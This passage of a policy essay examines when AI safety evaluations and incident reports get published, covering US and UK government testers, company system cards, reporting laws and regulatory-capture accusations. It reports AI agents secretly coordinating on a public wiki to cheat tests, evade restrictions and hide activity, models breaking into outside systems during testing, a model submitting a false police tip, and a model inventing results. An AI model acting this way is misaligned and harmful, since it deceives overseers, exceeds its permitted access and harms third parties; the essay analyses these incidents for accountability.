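The same assessment found that American models, which it does not name, reached step 28.5 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. In a separate test, they gained the most serious kind of control over a program in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. These results show that the American models were the more dangerous attackers when testers switched off their safeguards, but the assessment's main message was that a Chinese model lagged behind American ones.

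### Security or political control?

Keeping evaluation results secret is easiest to defend for unreleased models. A report that such a model is unusually good at cyberattacks could show spies which company to steal from. Developers also give evaluators access voluntarily, and might stop if they expected bad publicity. Neither concern applies to Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so officials could have had an honest reason for treating the two groups differently.

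These arguments are much weaker for American models already on sale. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that the centre can publish scores without explaining how to carry out an attack. Unlike a delay under coordinated disclosure, the pause also had no announced end date. It did not delay any launch, and Anthropic began general sales of a version of its model with extra safeguards in the same week the pause became public.

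Several other events made political interference seem more plausible. According to reports that Transformer cites, the White House had removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department deleted details of the centre's testing agreements from its website without explanation. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). According to the *Journal*, the executive order also gave Cairncross more influence, so he had an institutional interest in a weaker CAISI.

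None of this shows that anyone wanted to hide a particular result. An official worried about biological weapons and an official protecting an American company could have given the same instruction. A reviewer with security clearance could look for evidence of the motive in the unpublished reports. The security explanation would be convincing if the reports contained usable details of attacks, but not if they were mostly scores that would embarrass companies close to the White House.

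### The position after the midterm elections

The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still asking for it four weeks before the 3 November midterm elections.

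By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Five days after the elections, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also said the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing is too strong, since NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks.

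Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. Transformer's account of the June shutdown suggests that the centre badly needed influence inside government, but outsiders would have less reason to trust its reports if the president's staff saw them first.

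There is no evidence that officials withheld reports because of the midterms, and the instruction came five months before the vote. Still, Americans voted while anxiety about AI was growing, without any recent government evaluation of a named American model. Such reports might have changed few votes, since most experiments in informing voters have had weak results. They could have been more useful to members of Congress, who had begun asking for them in June.

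### The UK AI Security Institute

Like the American centre, the UK AI Security Institute belongs to a government department and has no power to block a model, but it has far more money. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times the American centre's regular $10 million. Transformer puts it at almost six times the American total, which in its count includes a loan to the centre. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

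In February 2024 the institute said it would keep the details of its evaluation methods confidential so that developers could not prepare for the tests, and would publish selected results without commercially sensitive or security information. This policy does not cover when to publish. The institute has no fixed release calendar and has not promised to publish every result, so it could delay an awkward finding without breaking a commitment.

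UK AISI sometimes says in advance what it plans to test, which makes it easier to notice if it doesn't publish the results. For example, before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and announced that it would run the same tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public.

The UK AI Safety Institute published its first major results on 20 May 2024, the day before an AI summit in Seoul. It had tested five unnamed leading models and found that simple tricks could defeat the safeguards of all five. Two days later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, unexpectedly called a general election, and pre-election restrictions on public bodies began on 25 May. If the summit had been a week later, the institute would probably have had to argue that its report was exceptional.

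On 20 June, two weeks before the vote, Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet and announced that the British institute had tested it before release. The institute does not appear to have published any evaluation during the campaign, so voters could read the company's statement that a test had taken place but not the testers' findings. This is a weakness of pre-election restrictions, which apply to government testers but not to the companies whose products they test.

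The institute was less quiet before the elections of 7 May 2026 for local councils and the Scottish and Welsh parliaments. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small company network. The finding had little to do with the elections, and there is no sign that it affected them.

The institute can also influence a launch without publishing anything if it tests the model privately beforehand. Transformer reports that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none from CAISI. Developers can fix flaws they learn about before launch, so early access probably matters more for safety than the date of the public report. But the public first learns of these findings from a document the company controls.

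The British record is better than the American one, but the institute has had easier decisions to make. It mostly examines American and Chinese models, so an alarming result seldom embarrasses a large British company or the minister responsible. It has also not had to decide whether to publish an urgent result during a general election campaign.

### The International AI Safety Report

A panel can avoid some suspicion by announcing from the start which decision it wants to inform. Governments at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, commissioned the International AI Safety Report for that purpose. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the work, and staff from the UK AI Security Institute coordinate it. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in. This gives the panel more freedom than the IPCC, whose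 member governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line.

| Edition | Published | Next summit | Notice | Main result of the summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, 21 May 2024 | 4 days | 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris, 10 February 2025 | 12 days | About 60 countries signed a general declaration; the US and Britain refused |
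| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, 16 February 2026 | 13 days | More than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration |

The most specific safety promises came from the summit for which the panel gave governments the least notice. If publishing just before a summit made governments act, more notice should have produced similar or better results. Three summits cannot establish a pattern, but other influences seem to have mattered more. The French hosts had shifted the Paris summit's emphasis from safety to investment and public benefit, and the new American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety.

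The report could hardly have shaped the Seoul promises in four days, since officials and companies negotiate such texts for weeks. It may have helped shape them earlier, because the governments' advisers had already seen drafts. If so, its influence came from those drafts, and the public release date mainly affected press coverage and what outsiders could say about the negotiations.

Working to a summit's timetable also made the evidence less current. The 2025 edition covered research published up to 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced much better test results for its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note about them. DeepSeek then released its R1 model nine days before publication, which changed many people's view of how far China was behind. The panel responded by issuing two shorter updates in October and November 2025, neither tied to a summit. Extra updates are a sensible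 way to keep an annual assessment useful, and they make it harder for governments to say that the evidence is out of date.

### The California report

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. The same day, he announced that he would seek advice from a group of experts. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the work that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

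The panel favoured more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers, outside testing and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Critics had reason to be wary of it, because the governor who appointed it had just rejected a safety bill, SB 1047, and Li had publicly opposed that bill and founded an AI company. But Li's opposition to SB 1047 also made the panel's support for new rules more persuasive. The panel took no position on any particular bill, which made it harder for opponents to treat the report as campaign material.

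The panel published a draft on 18 March 2025, invited comments and released the final version on 17 June. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. In July he expanded it to require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and said he was following the panel's recommendations. The legislature passed the bill on 13 September, 88 days after the final report. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

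This case has the best evidence in this section that a well-timed report influenced a decision. The law refers to the panel's work, and several of the law's main requirements match the panel's recommendations. Lawmakers also had time to use the report, unlike negotiators at the Seoul summit. If the panel had first published in October, lawmakers would have had to act without the report or wait until the following year.

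The date of the panel's report may have mattered less than the fact that Newsom had commissioned it. He would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed its recommendations. He might also have signed a narrower bill without any report, since SB 53 left out much of what companies had disliked in SB 1047, and Anthropic publicly supported it. Lawmakers adopted the recommendations that companies found easier to accept and did not require outside audits, although the panel had stressed the value of independent checks.

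The draft was probably as important as the final version. It gave Wiener almost six months to revise his bill, and gave companies and campaigners time to find mistakes before anyone voted. If Newsom had disliked the panel's conclusions in June, he could not have withheld them, because legislators had been reading the draft since March.

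## AI companies' safety reports and incident disclosures around product launches

A company launching an AI model rarely gives outsiders the months of notice that California's legislators had. It controls the launch date and most of the test results, and it may also control what outside testers say, because they normally have to sign a contract with the company before seeing an unreleased model.

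If a private laboratory had found the break-in from the invented case, it might have agreed to let the maker approve its report. The maker could then truthfully announce that independent experts had tested the model, and leave out what they found.

Companies also have an honest reason to wait until launch day to publish safety reports. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so earlier results may describe a version that customers never use.

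### Safety documents on launch day

In 2025 several safety documents came out late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March but did not publish a model card (Google's term for a system card) until mid-April. Google called the first release experimental, although members of the public were already using the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. No American law at the time set a deadline for these documents, so critics could only accuse the companies of breaking voluntary promises.

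Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to publish a report on each new or substantially changed model before or when they release it. Developers now normally publish on launch day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company issues a system card with every model release.

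Safety reports can contain bad news about the product. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reported a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour, as Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*.

SB 53 sets a deadline but no minimum notice, so a developer can comply by posting a long report minutes before sales begin. Some developers publish earlier. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic published detailed results for its Mythos model, including a large advance in hacking ability, before releasing it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies send the full report to the European Commission's AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the market. They need to publish only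 a summary, and only where it would help people assess or reduce the risks.

Rules that require reports at launch also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 requires its public report when a developer makes a model available to others. The most widely reported incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own tests, with no launch to prompt a report.

### OpenAI's agents and the German wiki

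An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing began leaving messages for one another on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters story carried by CP24, reports more than 15,000 edits. The agents shared ways to cheat on their tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

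| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents begin using the wiki |
| June | The site's moderator starts deleting pages, and the agents create backups |
| July | OpenAI discloses that other agents of its own broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| Some weeks before September | OpenAI officials learn of the wiki activity, according to two people who spoke to Reuters |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the edits |
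| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish |
| 5 September | OpenAI has confirmed the incident and promised a framework for reporting such cases |
| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has sent it an incident report, but will not say when |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes the framework with six reports of concerning behaviour |

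Four people told Reuters that attempts to investigate such activity more widely met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said it had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith. It also said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it. Before publication, OpenAI said it could not respond to findings that the researchers and Reuters had refused to show it. Nolan reports that unnamed employees described pressure from executives to keep quiet, and that OpenAI denied its lawyers had pressured anyone.

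OpenAI never said when it learned of the activity. The claim that officials knew for weeks rests on unnamed sources, although the researchers also saw OpenAI employees visit the site repeatedly after the agents had finished. The company may have been investigating and had nothing ready to publish. It could have supported that explanation by giving the date its staff connected the messages to its own agents.

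The defence that the two incidents were unrelated is also incomplete. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. The two incidents were similar because in both, agents turned a shared website or service into a message board to coordinate cheating on a test.

Irwin (2026) reported on 4 September, in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, that OpenAI had released the model the night before. OpenAI already knew that a report was coming because it had asked to see it. But companies usually plan major launches well ahead, and the researchers had found the wiki only in late August. No public evidence shows that OpenAI moved the launch forward or that the researchers timed their report to spoil it. The first customers had to judge a harder-to-monitor model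 without knowing that OpenAI's agents had recently spent two months hiding messages on a public website.

Earlier disclosure would probably not have led Congress to act quickly. Irwin reports that the Senate was in recess until 14 September, that House leaders had just cut two weeks from their calendar for the midterm campaign, and that requests for hearings on the Hugging Face breach had not led to any. But other developers could have used the information immediately. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, Anthropic searched its own records in response.

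### Anthropic's disclosures and the false police tip

On 30 July Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Acharya and colleagues' model predicts that firms will release bad news soon after a rival does, when it looks less unusual. OpenAI's earlier disclosure had also shown Anthropic what to look for, which is a simpler explanation for the timing in this case.

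Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company, in its hurry to disclose, first relied on an automated search that missed some runs. In August it found a fourth break-in, from January, while gathering records for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It published this finding on 9 September, after widening the search to about 481 million records and finding nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had waited for the full search, the public would have learned of the first three break-ins about six weeks later. Publishing the incomplete result was the better choice because the correction added a case without undermining the earlier ones.

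On 9 October Anthropic disclosed less serious actions that its models had taken on real websites. In some cases the models had exploited software flaws or reached data that a website offered only for a fee. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the form for tips, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

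The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company told the police on 7 October. Anthropic published its account two days later. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

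Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip after 72 days, and the police heard about it nine days later. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but a reporting deadline that begins at discovery could not. Anthropic was preparing a report on several cases, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says that it also briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. But the nine-day delay is harder to excuse, because Anthropic could have warned the police about their own case without waiting for the rest. The delay did little harm only because the tip had gone to spam and no detective had seen it.

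Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police chose to identify themselves, so readers could compare the company's account with that of the people affected. After these discoveries, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

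### Reporting deadlines

SB 53 and the EU's rules already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will add another from 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or after someone steals or tampers with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
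| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report by that office |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Normally nothing |

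*SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.*

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "without undue delay", and the deadlines in days come from the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Those reports will also go to authorities and not to the public, and an amendment has postponed these duties until at least December 2027.

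None of these rules clearly covers the wiki incident. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code's deadlines do not apply to this kind of event. SB 53 comes closer. Its deception clause applies when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents on the wiki hid their behaviour during tests of other abilities, so the dispute would be over whether this showed such an increase in risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

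By the time Reuters published, OpenAI would have missed a 15-day deadline only if it had learned of the activity before 20 August. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the false tip, which would have met a 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour deadline by six days.

The deadlines also don't prevent a launch. Suppose the maker in the invented case learns on the Monday that someone died after the company lost control of the model in an earlier trial. If nobody else is in imminent danger, SB 53 gives the maker 15 days to tell the state. It could launch as planned on the fourteenth day and report on the fifteenth, and customers might not be told even then. A better rule would require developers to report any known serious incident before launching a related model and to include a short public account in the system card.

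### Reports on a regular schedule

Some safety reports are not tied to a launch or an accident. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its own safety policy. SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should make public about internal use.

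Regular reports can show problems that a system card misses because they appeared after launch or in a model that never went on sale. These reports can also be out of date by the time they are published. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out at the end of October but assessed the models deployed as of summer 2025. It concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the models' own actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR published its independent review at the same time, so readers could compare the company's judgement with an outside one from the start.

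A schedule of three to six months is looser than a statistical office's calendar because it leaves a company up to three months to choose a date. That is enough time to publish a reassuring report before a launch or hold an awkward one until after it. Announcing the exact date in advance would remove most of that choice, though the company could still publish an urgent finding sooner.

### When outside testers may publish

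An outside tester with its own right to publish can release a finding before the company is ready. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later, on 23 October, alongside another independent report. The incident was awkward for the institute too, because it had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its standard practice.

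Private testers depend more on what their contracts allow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses assessments in which outside experts work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents, so even an outside investigation did not guarantee a complete account.

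A contract could let the company keep an assessment secret or announce only that it took place, or it could allow publication of a summary or a detailed report. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The company would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but the testers would keep control of the text and say whether any removal affected their conclusions.

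Anthropic used part of this approach in its risk report on Mythos Preview. The company planned to show some outside reviewers the passages it had removed and ask whether the removals were appropriate. Reviewers can then object to a deletion that protects only the company's image, although the public must trust them to do so.

The testers' right to publish is of limited use before a launch if the developer can take as long as it likes to review the report. The contract should give the developer a fixed number of days for the review and let the testers publish if it does not reply. It should also specify what happens if the launch moves forward. Without such terms, the developer could delay a critical report by asking for one more correction.

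Outside assessment may soon become more regular. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has committed to a continuing arrangement. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its safety requirements. A compliance audit may be narrower than an investigation of how the models behave, so it might not uncover another wiki.

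### Share offerings

A company going public also has its filing date to consider when it times disclosures. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, 17 days after its report on the police tip and three days after its assessment of the British test. There are ordinary explanations for this timing, even if it might look calculated. Anthropic had found the tip less than a month before the filing, and it had said on 9 September that it planned to assess the British incident.

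American law restricts what a company may say during an offering of its shares. Investors also call this a quiet period, but unlike a central bank's, it is meant to stop the company from stirring up demand outside the prospectus, the formal document that describes the business and its risks. Before the company files, publicity that encourages people to buy can count as an illegal offer. After it files, written offers must generally take the form of a prospectus. If the company breaks these rules, buyers may be able to get their money back.

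These restrictions still allow a company to release factual information meant for customers rather than investors, provided that it has regularly released the same kind of information before and keeps to a similar timing and form. A developer that already publishes safety reports on a schedule is therefore legally safer than one that issues its first reassuring report a week after filing. This gives companies a commercial reason to adopt a release calendar well before they sell shares.

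The law also discourages companies from hiding bad news. The prospectus must describe material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors can sue if it contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission when the filing took legal effect, so a company that learns of a serious incident before then has a strong reason to update the document. But because materiality depends on importance to investors, a false tip in a police spam folder would be unlikely to qualify, however much it mattered to the victim's family.

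Publicly traded companies must describe their material risks in regular filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) explains that US law treats silence differently from misleading wording. Private investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still act. A company that describes a danger as merely possible after it has already happened may be misleading investors. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had described the misuse of users' data in this way.

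### What companies disclose after an incident

In a November 2026 study, Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether AI incidents lead companies to change these filings. They collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies and sorted the risks into 24 types, such as discrimination and security flaws. AI models did most of the sorting, and the researchers checked samples against a human's judgement. They found 972 cases of a company disclosing a type of AI risk for the first time. Only 6% of these came within a year of the company's own incident of that type.

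Most of the new disclosures seem to have followed a wider rise in discussion of AI's dangers. Of the 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and 27% came in the first three months of 2024.

The 6% figure does not measure how often companies ignore their own accidents, because many had no recorded incident in the previous year. Better evidence comes from the 1,049 incidents the study found of a type that the companies involved had not previously disclosed. Companies disclosed that type of risk in their next regular filing or reported the incident itself in only 9% of these cases. Even companies that had already mentioned the risk seldom added anything specific. Meta, for example, included AI agents in its list of risks after hackers had used its AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, but did not acknowledge the takeovers.

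Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents in the main analysis. Many of the others may have been too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet, and the databases miss incidents that received no news coverage. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private companies. Still, it shows that fixed release dates do not ensure disclosure. Companies file every few months on a predictable schedule, but most of these reports add little about what went wrong since the last one. A schedule for AI safety reports would also need to specify their contents, including any known incidents.

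SEC rules adopted in 2023 give some listed companies four business days to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material. Researchers cited by Allmendinger and colleagues have proposed a similar filing for AI incidents. Such filings would reach the public sooner than SB 53's annual summary, but they would cover only listed companies, and only incidents that mattered to investors.

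### Coordinated disclosure and the cryptography statement

Security researchers have well-tested rules for delaying publication of a finding. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw. If the manufacturer meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. Since July 2025, the team has also announced which product is affected and when the 90 days end, within about a week of reporting a flaw. This lets outsiders know that a finding exists and check whether the team keeps to its deadline, while giving attackers little they can use.

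Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar approach to a much larger problem on 5 December 2026, when they published a joint statement on cryptography. Each had separately found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the algorithms that protect the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or release their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They said that newer American standards, designed to resist attack by quantum computers, were not affected, and that both companies would switch to them in the first half of 2027.

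This delay has a strong justification. A software company can often repair a flaw in weeks, but banks, governments and manufacturers may need years to replace a cryptographic method in all their systems. Publishing the mathematics immediately could help attackers long before everyone had switched. The public statement still gave organisations a reason to start switching, which they can do without knowing how the attack works.

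According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use and posed no immediate threat, so outsiders did not have to rely on the companies' word alone. OpenAI offered no comparable confirmation of when it had learned about the wiki. Disclosure by OpenAI also carried a much smaller risk of helping attackers, since it could have described what its agents did without publishing every trick they had shared.

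The companies also stood to gain from the announcement, which advertised the abilities of models they had not yet released and came about six weeks after Anthropic filed to sell shares. Governments therefore have reason to check such claims before repeating them, although the companies' interests do not make the warning less sound.

Even a vague warning can move markets. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement, although the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. Anyone who knew beforehand could have profited by betting on the fall. Recording who has access to unreleased findings and banning them from trading, as proposed for the institute, would help prevent this.

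## AI risk warnings before votes and elections, and the charge of regulatory capture

When an AI company warns that its technology is dangerous while lawmakers are considering a rule, opponents often argue that the company wants the rule because rivals would find it harder to comply, and that the company published the warning to frighten lawmakers into acting. There is little sign that anyone made this accusation when OpenAI reported a new risk during a dispute over a California bill in 2024. Anthropic faced it within days of publishing a report in 2025. By September 2026 President Trump was making a version of it during an election campaign.

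### OpenAI's o1 and California's SB 1047

In late August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. OpenAI had opposed the bill in an August letter, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules.

On 12 September OpenAI launched early versions of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and published the system card the same day. OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. No earlier OpenAI model had scored above low in that category. In OpenAI's tests, o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but it could not enable novices to reproduce one. OpenAI did not say when these results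 were ready.

Supporters of the bill used the finding immediately. Yoshua Bengio told the Financial Times that a medium rating made laws like SB 1047 more urgent. Five days after the launch, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee that o1 was the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk. The same day, Newsom told a business conference that he was worried about the bill's chilling effect on the industry.

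He vetoed it on 29 September, 17 days after the card came out. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he called for rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. The card contained evidence of that kind, but nothing suggests it changed his mind.

OpenAI had no obvious political reason to choose that date, because the finding helped a bill it opposed. It could have kept the finding from Newsom by delaying the launch less than three weeks. It did have a commercial reason to rate the risk lower, since under its own rules it could release a model rated medium but not one rated high. A suspicious reader would therefore have had more reason to ask whether OpenAI understated the danger than whether it exaggerated it.

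### Anthropic's report on AI-run espionage

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, so it probably had the main facts by the end of that month, about six weeks before it published the report.

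The nearest political decision was whether the federal government would block state AI laws. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. Five days after Anthropic published, Trump called for a single federal standard, and a draft executive order against state laws leaked a day later. Republican leaders also tried to add a ban to the annual defence bill. The events came so close together that a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, *Trump's Draft AI Preemption Order, EU AI Act Delays*, covered both the draft order and the espionage report.

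Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, responded to the report by calling for AI regulation to become an immediate national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack, a technology news site. LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models, which anyone can download and modify, regulated out of existence. He was reportedly preparing to leave Meta at the time, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

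David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had made the same charge a month earlier. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The essay is evidence of what Clark believed, or wanted readers to believe, but Sacks did not identify a false finding.

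Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks in a statement on 21 October. He wrote that Anthropic would prefer a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic was using that law to crush start-ups, but not to LeCun's charge, because Meta is far too large to qualify. In the espionage report, Anthropic said that it was publishing the case to help others strengthen their defences.

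Security researchers doubted the report would help much. They complained that it lacked indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. One consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The Stack pointed out that the security firm Volexity had included such details in an October report on suspected Chinese hackers who used AI. Anthropic said the attackers had relied on common open-source hacking tools, but did not name any.

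Without those details, outsiders could not confirm how much of the work Claude had done or who was behind the attack. The omission does not show that Anthropic wrote the report to influence a law. The company also reported that Claude had often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, which made the attack sound less formidable. Claude is also a closed model, so the case was an awkward argument for restricting open ones. A supporter of restrictions could reply that Anthropic could detect the attack and ban the accounts, which nobody can do when a model runs on the attacker's own computers.

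The dates only weakly support the accusation. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, when Anthropic had probably just finished its main investigation. A company timing its findings to win regulation would have had a strong reason to publish a short account before the signing. Anthropic may have needed the extra weeks to warn victims and work with the authorities. That would be normal for a security finding, but Anthropic did not publish a timetable that outsiders could check.

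In December Congress left the ban on state AI laws out of the defence bill, and on the 11th Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Many state officials from both parties had opposed a federal ban for their own reasons, and nothing indicates that the espionage report affected either decision.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X and called for a pause in AI development, so that superhuman systems would not escape their makers' control. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, and that OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards on 21 September. Amodei wanted an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and coordinated international safeguards, according to TechSpot's *Trump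 calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the midterm elections |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | 52 |
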